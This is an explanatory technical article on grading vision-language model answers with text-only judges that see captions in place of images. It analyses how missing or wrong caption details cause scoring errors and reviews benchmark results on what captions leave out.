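# Information lost when images are converted to text for reward scoring

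## Scoring an answer about an image without seeing the image

Developers of AI systems that answer questions about photographs, scanned pages and charts need an automatic way to grade the answers. In one method, a model writes a description of the image, and a separate, text-only language model grades each answer against that description. This method is cheap and lets developers reuse the many good existing tools for judging text. But descriptions leave things out, and the grader can't check the image for what is missing.

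### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, usually a single number, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers can sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). They can also use the scores to train a model, called the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives bad answers high scores, training will make the policy produce such answers more often.

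Most reward models learn from pairs of answers. In the standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each training example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that the annotator chose and an answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. The model's scores $r$ define a probability that the chosen answer wins:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

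Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being chosen, and a gap of zero gives each answer a 50% chance.

Pointwise scoring rates one answer at a time, while pairwise scoring takes two answers together and picks the better one. A model trained on pairs can still score answers singly, and *PaTaRM* (2025) notes that standard reward models do this. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise scoring when every candidate needs its own score and pairwise scoring when relative quality is what matters. For ten answers to one prompt, *RewardAnything* (2025) counts 45 comparisons if every answer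 is compared with every other, against ten calls for a pointwise model. Pointwise scores also cannot depend on the order of answers in the prompt, which *J1* (2025) lists among their advantages.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if a developer prompts it with judging instructions, the question, and the answer or answers. A text judge is a reward model or a prompted language model that receives only text. An image judge is a reward model or a prompted vision-language model that receives the image itself.

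### Why use a judge without vision

Preference data is much more plentiful for text than for images. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million text preference pairs and trained on a curated 26 million of them. Human annotators verified a small core, and language models extended the labelling from there. The default training set for the image-judge experiments in *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had about 200,000 pairs, 130 times fewer than the curated text set. It was taken from an earlier image judge, R1-Reward, and combines several older collections. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still describes annotated pairs for vision-language models as expensive to collect and prone to inconsistency. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) responds to the shortage by training an image judge partly on captions in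 place of images, so that the judge can build on what it learned from text.

With so much data, text judges have become good and small. The Skywork models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the best one beat every earlier open reward model on all seven text benchmarks Liu and colleagues tried. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict also remain mostly text-only, according to *Flex-Judge* (2025), partly because written rationales about images cost more to collect.

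Skill at judging text carries over to images to some extent. In the *BaseReward* experiments, adding text-only preference data improved image judges' verdicts on image tasks. This makes sense, since much of judging an answer about an image has little to do with the image, such as checking whether the answer addresses the question, reasons coherently, and avoids contradicting itself. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, rely on this by having five text reward models vote on pairs of answers about an image, with a caption as the only evidence of what the image contains.

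Scoring from text can also save money. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) give a price of $1.50 per million tokens for their text judge, about a twentieth of the $30 for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-capable model, at early 2024 prices. They put the cost of their text judge at under $20, compared with $3,000 for 10,000 human judgements in an earlier project. The $20 probably refers to a smaller batch than the 120,000 answers they scored, because it would buy about 13 million tokens, or around 110 per answer, which looks too few for a prompt with a detailed caption. It also cannot include the cost of the captions, which came from GPT-4V. However, a developer pays for each description only once, no matter how many answers the judge scores against it.

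### From image to score

The process has four steps:

1. The image goes to a perception model, which may be a captioning model, a text reader, an object detector or a general vision-language model.
2. The perception model produces a description, meaning any text that stands in for the image.
3. The description goes into the text judge's prompt together with the question and one or more answers.
4. The judge returns a score for each answer, or names the better of two.

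For an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the perception model $P$ produces a description $d = P(v)$, and the judge $J$ returns a score $s = J(d, q, a)$. The image affects this score only through $d$. A judge that sees the image would compute $J(v, q, a)$ instead.

Descriptions come in several forms. A caption is ordinary prose, from one sentence to several paragraphs long. An optical character recognition (OCR) transcript reproduces the writing in the image as text. An object list names the things in the image, sometimes with their positions. MMHal-Bench, a test for invented details in answers about images, gives its text judge such a list. A scene graph records objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "cup, left of, till". Developers can also combine these forms, for instance by appending a transcript to a caption.

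Zhang, Gui and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about video, using scores from a judge that received captions instead of video frames. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos and had GPT-4V write a detailed caption from them. The model being trained, called the policy, then answered 20,000 questions six times each. For each answer, ChatGPT received the question, a reference answer, the policy's answer and the caption, and it wrote a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. The team counted scores of 3 or more as good and lower scores as bad. They randomly picked one good and one bad answer for each question, and dropped questions whose six answers were all good or all bad. This left about 17,000 pairs, which they used to train the policy with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement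 learning loop.

In *SafeCap* (2026), a system message tells a text-only model that it cannot see the image and must answer the question using only the description. To grade the caption, a judge rates how well the reply meets the needs of the question, and a caption that supports a useful reply earns a higher reward. *CapRL* (2025) also assumes that a language model without vision can answer questions about an image if the caption is detailed and accurate, but an accurate caption can easily lack detail.

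### The café photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a café counter with three cups to the left of a till. A small board gives the price of a flat white as £3.80. The perception model produces this caption: "Cups and a till stand on a café counter beneath a price board". Someone asks how many cups there are, which side of the till they are on, and what a flat white costs. The policy produces two answers, A and B. (The photograph, the caption and both answers are inventions for illustration, and come from no dataset or experiment.)

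| | Photograph | Caption | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cups | three | "cups", no number | three | four |
| Side of the till | left | no side | left | right |
| Price of a flat white | £3.80 | a price board, no price | £3.80 | £3.30 |

Answer A is right on all three points and answer B is wrong on all three, but both fit the caption. The caption doesn't specify the number of cups, which side of the till they are on, or the price on the board, so it allows for four cups, cups to the right of the till, and a price of £3.30. A text judge given only this caption has no evidence about the image that favours A. If it scores one answer higher, it must be for another reason, perhaps the wording or a general expectation about what coffee costs.

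The caption is accurate and a decent one-sentence summary of the scene, but it omits the three facts needed for this question. A different description might include some of them. An OCR transcript could include the price, and an object list with one entry per cup would show how many cups there are, but neither would provide both. Real cases are messier, because a single answer usually mixes right and wrong claims and a description covers only some of them.

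### When the judge also has a reference answer

Some text judges also receive a reference answer, which the developers treat as correct. This can reduce the task to comparing texts. If the reference for the café question is "Three cups, to the left of the till; a flat white costs £3.80", it supplies the facts that the caption left out, and the judge can mark A right and B wrong without the caption or the photograph.

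Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained *Vero*, a family of open vision-language models from Princeton, by reinforcement learning on 600,000 examples from 59 datasets, with a separate scoring rule for each kind of answer. A program checks answers that are a number, a letter or a box drawn around an object. A text judge, Qwen3-32B, scores open-ended answers. Its prompt mentions an image "that is not shown to you" and instructs the judge to treat the reference answer as the truth about any visual content. The prompt has slots for the conversation, the policy's answer and the reference, but none for a separate description of the image. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1 as $(s-1)/9$.

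In a setup like this, the judge relies on a reference answer instead of a description of the image, and the reference can have the same gaps. Several of the datasets that Sarch and colleagues route to the judge are captioning sets, where the task is to describe an image and the reference is itself a caption. The Vero prompt also asks the judge to accept any valid variation on the reference. If the policy mentions a plant beside the till and the reference does not, the judge has no evidence for deciding whether the plant is a good extra detail or an invention. Training data normally includes reference answers, but a new question from a user usually doesn't come with one, and a developer might still want to pick the best of several answers to it.

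The source of the reference answer also matters. In the video project, ChatGPT used each caption to write three questions, each with a reference answer. Zhang, Gui and colleagues chose this method to keep the training data consistent with the captions, which it does. But a reference written from a caption cannot add any fact about the video that the caption lacks, unless ChatGPT guessed it. For example, ChatGPT might turn the café caption into a question about what is on the counter, with "cups and a till" as the reference. If the policy then added that there were four cups, the judge could not check the number, because neither the caption nor the reference would contain it.

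## How a missing detail becomes a scoring error

Suppose a second photograph of the café shows four cups to the right of the till and a flat white priced at £3.30. The perception model could give it the same caption as the first. For this photograph, answer B is right on all three points and answer A is wrong.

The text judge computes $J(d, q, a)$, and its inputs are the same for both photographs. If it gives A a 7 and B a 5 for the first photograph, it must do the same for the second, so it ranks one pair correctly and the other wrongly. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, its accuracy across them is 50%, whatever rule it follows. Picking at random doesn't change this, because a judge that picks A with probability $\pi$ is right with probability $\pi$ on the first photograph and $1-\pi$ on the second, which averages to one half. When one kind of photograph is more common,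 the judge does best by always picking the answer that is correct for that kind.

A larger judge or a longer chain of reasoning has the same problem. CAREVL uses five reward models that vote, so if one misreads the caption, the others can outvote it. But all five read the same caption, so they all lack the details it omits. To tell the two photographs apart, the judge needs another source of facts, such as a reference answer or a second look at the image.

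### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a general version of this argument. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

In words, processing $Y$ can lose information about $X$ but can never add any. For a text judge, $X$ is the image $V$, $Y$ is the description $D$ and $Z$ is the score $S$. Given the question $Q$,

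$$I(V;S \mid Q) \le I(V;D \mid Q)$$

provided that the image can affect the score only through the description.

A short caption can still carry a lot of information. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) starts from captions of about 180 words and has a text-only model shorten them in steps, down to eight words. Each version is made from the previous one, so a fact dropped at one step cannot be recovered later. A thirty-word caption in this series carries about 100 nats, or 144 bits. Telling three cups from four takes one bit if both are equally likely. The café caption could therefore easily have included the cup count, but the perception model described other details instead.

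The condition on the inequality matters, because a text judge also reads the answers, and the policy saw the image when it wrote them. The answers $A$ are a second route from the image to the score. The correct limit is

$$I(V;S \mid Q) \le I(V;D \mid Q) + I(V;A \mid D,Q)$$

where the last term is whatever the answers reveal about the image beyond the description. It would be zero if the policy had also worked from the description alone.

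Suppose the policy answers the café question ten times and eight of the answers give three cups. That is some evidence for three, since the other photograph would probably have produced more fours. A judge that reads all ten answers can use this agreement, as well as how plausible or coherent each answer is, but it can't check any of them against the image. If the policy tends to miscount cups that partly hide each other, the eight answers may all repeat the same mistake.

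Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested how well a text-only judge can choose between models that have seen the image. They took pairs of vision-language models that disagreed about a question, had them argue for two rounds, and asked the judge for the answer. On the disputed questions, the four models alone were right between 30.7% and 55.0% of the time. The judge was right 58.6% to 60.5% of the time, depending on which model's disputes it was settling, so it still got about four in ten wrong. The judge also read a description of the image from each model, so the arguments alone may not explain its gain over the models. Some of the questions were mathematical or college-level, and a text model can catch a bad inference in those without seeing the image.

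The inequality limits what an ideal judge could do, but real judges don't use all the information they receive. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) notes that practitioners often process their data before classifying it, even though no processing can make an optimal classifier more accurate. In *Image Captioners Sometimes Tell More Than Images They See*, Udo and Koshinaka (2023) found that classifiers that read captions of disaster photographs sometimes beat standard classifiers that saw the images. This is consistent with the inequality because the captions made information in the photographs easier to use without adding any. A text judge with a good caption may likewise beat a weak image judge. But when the caption omits a detail, the text judge can only guess or rely on the answers it is scoring.

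### Three sources of error

A text judge can get a visual detail wrong for three different reasons:

- **Omission:** the description leaves the detail out, as when the café caption gives no number of cups.
- **Misstatement:** the description gets the detail wrong, for instance by reporting four cups when there are three.
- **Misreading:** the description is right, but the judge draws the wrong conclusion. It might read "cups to the left of the till" and still accept an answer that puts them on the right.

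The first two often occur together. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) had vision-language models write detailed captions for photographs of pets, then had a text-only model identify each animal from its caption. The captions tended to give broad categories and leave out finer ones such as breed, and the finer details they did include were often inaccurate.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated faults in the text from faults in the model reading it. A vision-language model wrote notes on the visual evidence it had found for a question, and a text-only model tried to answer the question from those notes. For 979 cases, three annotators judged whether the notes contained enough information to work out the correct answer.

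| | Notes sufficient | Notes insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reader succeeded | 56.2% | 4.5% |
| Reader failed | 9.2% | 30.1% |

The notes were insufficient in 34.6% of cases, nearly four times as often as the reader failed with sufficient notes. So a better reader would have fixed only a minority of the failures. The reader also succeeded in about one in eight of the cases with insufficient notes, presumably through background knowledge or luck. Ordinary captions would probably be insufficient more often, because the model could see the question when it wrote its notes. The annotators' "insufficient" label covers both omissions and misstatements, so these rates don't show how common each was.

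### Accuracy when one detail decides

A simple formula shows how these errors affect a judge's choices. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one gets a visual detail right and the other gets it wrong. Let $c$ be the chance that the description gives the detail correctly, $w$ the chance that it gives it incorrectly, and $m$ the chance that it omits it, so $c + w + m = 1$. Let $p$ be the judge's accuracy when it has to guess.

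Assume that the judge follows the description whenever the description states the detail. It then picks the right answer every time in the first case and never in the second. In the third case it is right with probability $p$. Its accuracy on such pairs is

$$c \cdot 1 + w \cdot 0 + m \cdot p = c + mp$$

With $c = 0.6$, $w = 0.1$, $m = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$, this gives $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.)

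The value of $p$ needn't be 0.5, because a language model has a prior over what is normal. This prior raises $p$ above 0.5 when the truth is ordinary and lowers it when the truth is unusual. Suppose the café's board lists coffee at £8.30. A judge whose prior puts coffee between £3 and £4 will tend to prefer a wrong answer of £3.80. If $p = 0.3$, accuracy falls to $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.69$.

The judge gets a pair wrong with probability $1 - p$ when the description omits the deciding detail, and always when the description misstates it. Even a judge that guesses perfectly, with $p = 1$, would reach only 0.9 accuracy here, because it would still follow the description in the 10% of cases where the description is wrong. This assumes that each misstatement matches the wrong answer. If the caption gives five cups and the answers give three and four, the caption contradicts both and the judge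 has to guess, so this case counts as an omission.

The formula also assumes that the judge never misreads the description. If the judge has probability $e$ of picking the opposite of what the description supports, accuracy becomes $c(1-e) + we + mp$. With $e = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The small middle term covers cases where the description is wrong but the judge misreads it and picks the right answer.

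### Why an average score can hide the loss

Most test sets contain many pairs that don't turn on a missing detail. One answer may contradict itself, ignore the question or make an error in arithmetic, and a text judge can see all of that. Suppose 40% of pairs turn on details like the ones above and the judge gets 90% of the rest right. Its total accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.84$$

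If the descriptions had always given the deciding detail correctly, the total would have been 0.94. The loss is 25 percentage points on the affected pairs but 10 overall. In a test set where 10% of pairs depend on such details, the same judge with the same descriptions would score 0.885, and the overall loss would be 2.5 points. A developer who sees only the total can't tell whether the descriptions are good or few pairs depend on such details.

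The risk of a scoring error also depends on how many details the answers disagree about. Answers A and B in the café example disagree about three, so a description that mentions any one of them helps the judge choose between the answers. If each detail has a 30% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the chance that all three are absent is $0.3^3$, or about 3%. If two answers differ only on the price, the chance that the description omits the only useful detail is 30%. A benchmark that pairs good answers with very bad ones will therefore overstate how well sparse descriptions work.

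Many benchmark questions barely need the image in the first place. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a measure of this need:

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

Here $A$ is the correct answer, not the policy's, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. When this reduction is close to zero, even an empty description loses almost no information about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues didn't estimate this quantity directly, but they tested five models without images. At least one of the five answered correctly on 46.1% of the questions, though some of those answers will have been lucky. The accuracy gained from the image varied from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across their ten domains, which range from chest X-rays to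 documents and video frames.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) ran a similar test on four leading models of late 2025 and six widely used benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned patterns in the questions that gave away the answers. These experiments tested answering, not judging, but a judge that can guess the right answer can usually prefer it too.

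Simple ratios between accuracy without and with the image can also mislead, because they give credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from chance, $g$, from both figures:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - g}{a_{\text{image}} - g}$$

Suppose a model gets 50% on four-option questions with the image and 40% without it. The raw ratio is 0.8, but guessing alone would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected ratio of $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. In the paper's audit of a small model, the raw ratios for BLINK and MathVerse were close, at 0.83 and 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. A text judge's score would depend much more on what its image descriptions contained for BLINK than for MathVerse.

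### Measuring the three sources apart

To find out where the errors come from, a developer can keep the questions and answers fixed and change what the judge receives. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) was an early test of this kind. It compared judges that received the image, no image, or a detailed description by GPT-4V in the image's place. Adding a human-written description and an option to decline gives a fuller set of tests:

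| What the judge receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| No description | How far guessing and clues in the answers can go |
| The usual description, with an "unanswerable" option | How often the judge finds the detail missing |
| A human-written description that includes the detail | How often the judge misreads correct text |
| The image | How much is lost by using text instead |

An "unanswerable" option lets the judge decline instead of guessing, so that omissions can be counted. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its test of captions. With the illustrative values above, an ideal judge would choose correctly on 60 of 100 pairs, choose wrongly on 10 and decline 30. If the developer then removed the option and the judge got 15 of those 30 right, $p$ would be 0.5. Real judges sometimes guess when they should decline, or decline when the text is sufficient.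 Some also treat an unmentioned detail as false instead of unknown, so it helps to have people check a sample of the descriptions against the images.

The instructions can also change $p$. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy without images fell markedly when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. The guessing test should therefore use the judge's normal prompt with only the description removed.

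A person writing a general caption will leave things out too, so whoever writes the human description has to know which details decide the pairs and include them without hinting at which answer is better. If the judge still picks the wrong answer, the error comes from the judge. How much the judge improves over its results with the usual description shows the combined effect of omissions and misstatements.

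For the last test, the judge should be a single model that accepts both text and images, because using two models would mix the effect of the description with the difference between the models. The judge may still misperceive the image, so its accuracy with the image is a practical baseline that a very good description could beat.

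## What captions of photographs leave out

The accuracy formula above depends on $c$, $w$ and $m$, the chances that a description states the deciding detail correctly, misstates it or omits it. One way to estimate them is to ask many questions about an image and see which a reader can answer from the caption alone.

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), an early paper on visual question answering, examined whether an ordinary caption holds enough information to answer people's questions about a photograph. Each photograph came with five one-sentence captions. To collect questions, the researchers asked people to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise the objects and the scene, using questions any human could answer from the image. They expected generic captions to be of little use for such questions, which ask for specific details. Captions were a single sentence then, but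 current models write several paragraphs on request.

### Answering from the caption alone

Yang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this kind, with 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The images are natural photographs, documents, online product pages, and "embodied AI" scenes, which are frames from robotics and first-person video datasets.

The team first listed 69 kinds of information that someone might need from an image, such as colour, containment or time of day. Three OpenAI models wrote questions for each kind. A text-only model then tried every question ten times, and the team dropped those it got right more often than expected by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions from the images. People reviewed every question on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the recorded answer.

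In the test itself, a vision-language model writes a caption without knowing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then reads the caption and picks an option for each question. Except on yes/no questions, it can also pick "Cannot answer from the caption". For a question with $K$ ordinary options, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reader is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{if it declines} \end{cases}$$

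On a question with four options, a reader who declines to answer scores 0.30, and one who guesses at random scores 0.25 on average, so a caption that leaves a fact out scores slightly better than one that makes the reader guess. If the reader always declines, a useless caption scores about 30% on these questions, so a score of 45% is only about 15 points better than a useless caption's.

The studies in this section measure question answering. None of them used a reward model to score answers, so applying their results to reward scores requires inference. It is fairly safe to infer that a judge can't use a fact that a reader can't find in the caption. It is harder to predict how often this affects a verdict, because that depends on which details the answers differ on. A policy's mistakes are probably concentrated on details that are hard to see, and captions are likely to be worse than average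 on those.

### The gap between image and caption

Yang and colleagues also had the captioning models answer the same questions directly from the images. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when captions replaced the images. The captions came from the prompt "Describe this image in detail".

| Captioning model | Natural | Documents | Products | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
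| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

Captions lose the least information on product pages, perhaps because a product photo usually has one obvious subject and a plain background. They lose the most on embodied scenes, which tend to be cluttered. Many of the questions about these scenes also concern the state or position of an object that a robot might have to pick up.

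How well a model answers questions from images is a poor predictor of how good its captions are. Averaged over the four groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are 1.1 points apart when they answer from the image, but their captions are 17 points apart. (The paper's introduction gives a gap of up to 32 points for this pair, but in the full results that is the gap between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision.) A developer choosing a captioner for a text judge should therefore test the captions themselves.

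There are two reasons to interpret the gaps with care. First, the captioning model answers from the image but Qwen2.5-72B answers from the caption, so some of the loss may come from the change of model. Second, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select the questions. If both models gave the recorded answer, the question went straight into the benchmark; otherwise, it had to pass human review. This selection partly explains GPT-5's 98% accuracy with the images and makes its gap look wider than it would on an unfiltered set.

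For natural photographs, the published scores allow a rough estimate of $c$, $m$ and $w$. The reader got 87% of the questions right from GPT-5's captions. The score exceeds the accuracy by the credit given for declining, which implies that the reader declined about 7% and got the other 6% wrong. For LLaVA-OneVision's captions, the reader got about 58% right, declined 28% and got 14% wrong. With a judge that guesses at chance when the detail is missing, $c + mp$ is about 0.90 for GPT-5's captions and 0.72 for LLaVA-OneVision's. These estimates hold only if answers disagree about the same mix of details that the benchmark's questions cover, which is doubtful. Some omissions are also counted as errors, because the reader cannot decline a yes/no question.

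### Which facts go missing

Some kinds of fact survive captioning much better than others. These are the average results for natural photographs across the captioning models:

| Kind of question | Score | Reader declined |
|---|---|---|
| Likely misreadings and absent objects | 85.3% | 10.0% |
| Setting, weather and light | 82.3% | 14.7% |
| Presence of objects | 77.7% | 4.3% |
| Actions and interactions | 76.9% | 22.4% |
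| Attributes, including counts | 69.0% | 32.5% |
| Spatial relations | 62.8% | 30.6% |

Captions do best on what someone would notice at a glance, such as the type of scene, which scores 88%. One likely cause is captioning models' training data. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, found that a sample of captions from MS COCO, a standard training set, averaged 10 words. Human descriptions in ImageInWords, a set written to be as detailed as possible, averaged 171. Ten words are enough to name the main objects and what they are doing. In one of the paper's examples, the caption "a lamp on a table" is correct but leaves out the lamp's urn-shaped ceramic base, the carved rings on its stem and the notebook beside it.

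Among spatial relations, distance scores 45%, orientation 52% and relative position 58%. These scores are low partly because there are so many relations to describe. Ten objects form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, each with a direction and a distance, and no caption of normal length covers more than a few of them. A caption writer can't know whether someone will ask about the cups and the till or about the till and the door.

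Common spatial words are also imprecise. "Near" fits several of the distances that a multiple-choice question might offer. "Left" depends on the viewpoint. Cups to the left of the till in the photograph are on the right for a barista facing the camera. If a caption uses the barista's viewpoint without saying so, a judge may penalise a correct answer given from the viewer's. None of these studies measured how often this happens, but a text judge can easily make this mistake because it has no picture to check which viewpoint the caption used.

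Yang and colleagues group counting with other attributes, such as colour, material and written text, and don't report a separate figure for it. The attribute category has the highest rate of declined questions in the table, at 32.5%. Counts probably contribute to this because vague plurals are normal in English. "Several cups" rules out one cup, but it doesn't help a judge choose between three and four. Giving an exact number is also risky, because the captioning model might miscount.

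Among attributes, colour and size score about 75%, compared with about 55% for texture and material. People often use colour to say which object they mean, as in "the red cup", so captions mention it in passing. People seldom use material this way, and it is also harder to judge from a photograph.

Captions can also easily omit an object's state. One natural-image question asks whether the canopy above a scooter is open or closed. It is open, but the reader failed to learn this from any model's caption. Even a caption that mentions the canopy would seldom need to specify that it is open.

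### Left out or described wrongly

When the reader declines, the caption has probably omitted the fact. When it picks a wrong option, either the caption is wrong or the reader has misread it. The scoring rule makes it possible to estimate the share of wrong answers from the table. With four options, it is

$$100 - s - 0.7d$$

where $s$ is the score and $d$ is the share declined, both in percent. This gives about 16% for spatial questions and 8% for attributes. These are minimums, because questions with fewer options would push both figures up. So the reader declined about as often on the two kinds of question, but it was wrong about twice as often on spatial ones.

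Longer captions show the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues moved from very short captions to very long ones, the share of spatial questions about natural photographs that the reader declined to answer fell by 43.9 points, but accuracy rose by only 35.3 points. On balance, about one in five of the questions that the reader stopped declining got a wrong answer. In those cases the longer captions are worse for a text judge, because a misstatement usually does more harm than an omission.

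The reader declined only 4.3% of questions about the presence of objects, but this figure can understate how often captions omit them. Many of these are yes/no questions such as "Is there a street sign?", where the reader has to pick an answer even if the caption mentions no sign. Going from very short to very long captions raised accuracy on these questions by 26.7 points, while declines fell by 5.3. Yang and colleagues interpret this as longer captions correcting errors. A simpler explanation is that longer captions mention more objects, and that the reader had been answering "no" about objects the short ones left out.

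### What a longer caption adds

Yang and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a very short caption, a detailed description and a very long one. The captions averaged 21, 317 and 471 words in the main analysis, and slightly more in the paper's supplement. Going from very short to detailed captions raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points across the 25 broad categories, or about 11 points per hundred extra words. Going from detailed to very long captions added 0.35 points, or about 0.2 per hundred extra words.

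GPT-5's captions of natural photographs follow the same pattern. The reader's accuracy rises from 41.6% with one-sentence captions to 86.7% with captions of a few paragraphs, and to 88.9% with longer ones. A developer who gives a text judge one-sentence captions therefore loses a lot of information, most of which a few paragraphs would recover. The small gain from longer captions hardly justifies the extra tokens.

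Jain and colleagues found that a caption may not need even a few hundred words. They compared several ways of captioning a set of detailed photographs by having a model answer multiple-choice questions from each caption. Captions from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model averaged 348 words and led to correct answers on 60.0% of the questions. After training with their method, which pushes the model's internal representation of an image towards that of a separate image encoder, the captions averaged 115 words and led to correct answers on 59.9%. The other methods also scored near 60%.

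The shorter captions were also more accurate. A judge model found support for 85% of their individual claims, compared with 79% for the original model's. The original model's extra 230 words added false statements without improving coverage. These results come from small models, and a stronger captioner might use the extra words better. Still, word count is a poor measure of coverage, and a text judge uses both the true and false claims in a long caption as evidence.

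### Facts the model saw but didn't write down

A caption can omit a fact because the captioning model never perceived it, or because the model could perceive it but didn't mention it. Asking the model directly about the fact can recover it in the second case, so it matters which case is more common.

On natural photographs, LLaVA-OneVision answered about 92% of the questions correctly from the image, and the reader answered 58% correctly from its captions. The reader therefore missed 42% of the questions, while the model missed only about 8%. Leaving lucky guesses aside, at most a fifth of the reader's misses can involve facts that the model also missed when asked. Perception errors explain an even smaller share for GPT-5, which answered 98% correctly from the images.

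Results for very short captions also suggest that what a model writes, rather than what it recognizes in the image, often limits accuracy. At that length, GPT-5's captions of natural photographs gave 41.6% accuracy, only 6 points more than LLaVA-OneVision's and 7 points less than those of Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model. A model that recognizes more in a photograph can't fit the extra detail into twenty words. When the prompt asked for detail, GPT-5's lead over LLaVA-OneVision grew to 29 points.

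Yang and colleagues draw a different conclusion about embodied scenes. Longer captions helped less there, with gains of 6 to 34 points depending on the category. They argue that the details are missing because current models don't understand these scenes well enough. The image results don't fit this explanation very well. GPT-5 answered 98% of the embodied questions from the images and LLaVA-OneVision answered 90%, so both could find most of the details when asked about them.

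The multiple-choice format matters, though, because it tells the model where to look and lists the candidate answers. Recognising that a canopy is open when the options are "open" and "closed" is easier than noticing it unprompted. The model might miss some of the facts that count as "seen" here if it were asked open-ended questions, which a judge's perception model would have to answer more often.

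### Captions in place of an agent's stored images

Newer work tests captions as a form of memory. An AI agent that uses a computer or plays a game can store past screens as images, or it can store captions of them and answer later questions from the text. Storing captions has the same problem as giving them to a text judge, since the captioner has to choose what to record before the question is asked.

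Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, took 245 questions about stored memories that included screenshots, game frames and photographs. Each memory contained enough information to answer its question when the dataset's reference captions replaced the images. The team then replaced these with captions by one of two models, which they had asked to write 3 to 6 sentences that would let someone who couldn't see the image answer questions about it. A language model that knew the correct answer checked whether the memory still contained the information needed.

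The memories were still sufficient in 60.8% of cases with captions by GPT-4o-mini and in 67.3% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. Most of the others kept only some of the necessary facts. The 67.3% figure is slightly too low because it counts nine failed checks as insufficient memories. The questions were chosen because a written caption could answer them, so the test excluded facts that the reference captions also left out. The loss on an ordinary set of questions would probably be larger.

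The paper's examples include both omissions and misstatements:

- A small loading spinner appears beside a mouse cursor. One caption leaves it out, and the other calls it a gear icon.
- A player in the game Minecraft holds green seeds. Neither caption mentions them, and one misidentifies other items in the player's inventory.
- Some dates on a whiteboard are crossed out. One caption omits the dates, while the other copies them but doesn't mention that they are crossed out.

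The whiteboard dates would be especially hard for a text judge to interpret. A caption that lists them looks thorough, and the judge might take it as evidence against an answer that says the plan had been abandoned.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered the 245 questions:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 53.9% |
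| Reference captions | 75.6% |
| Its own captions | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini's captions | 46.9% |
| Original images plus its own captions | 52.1% |

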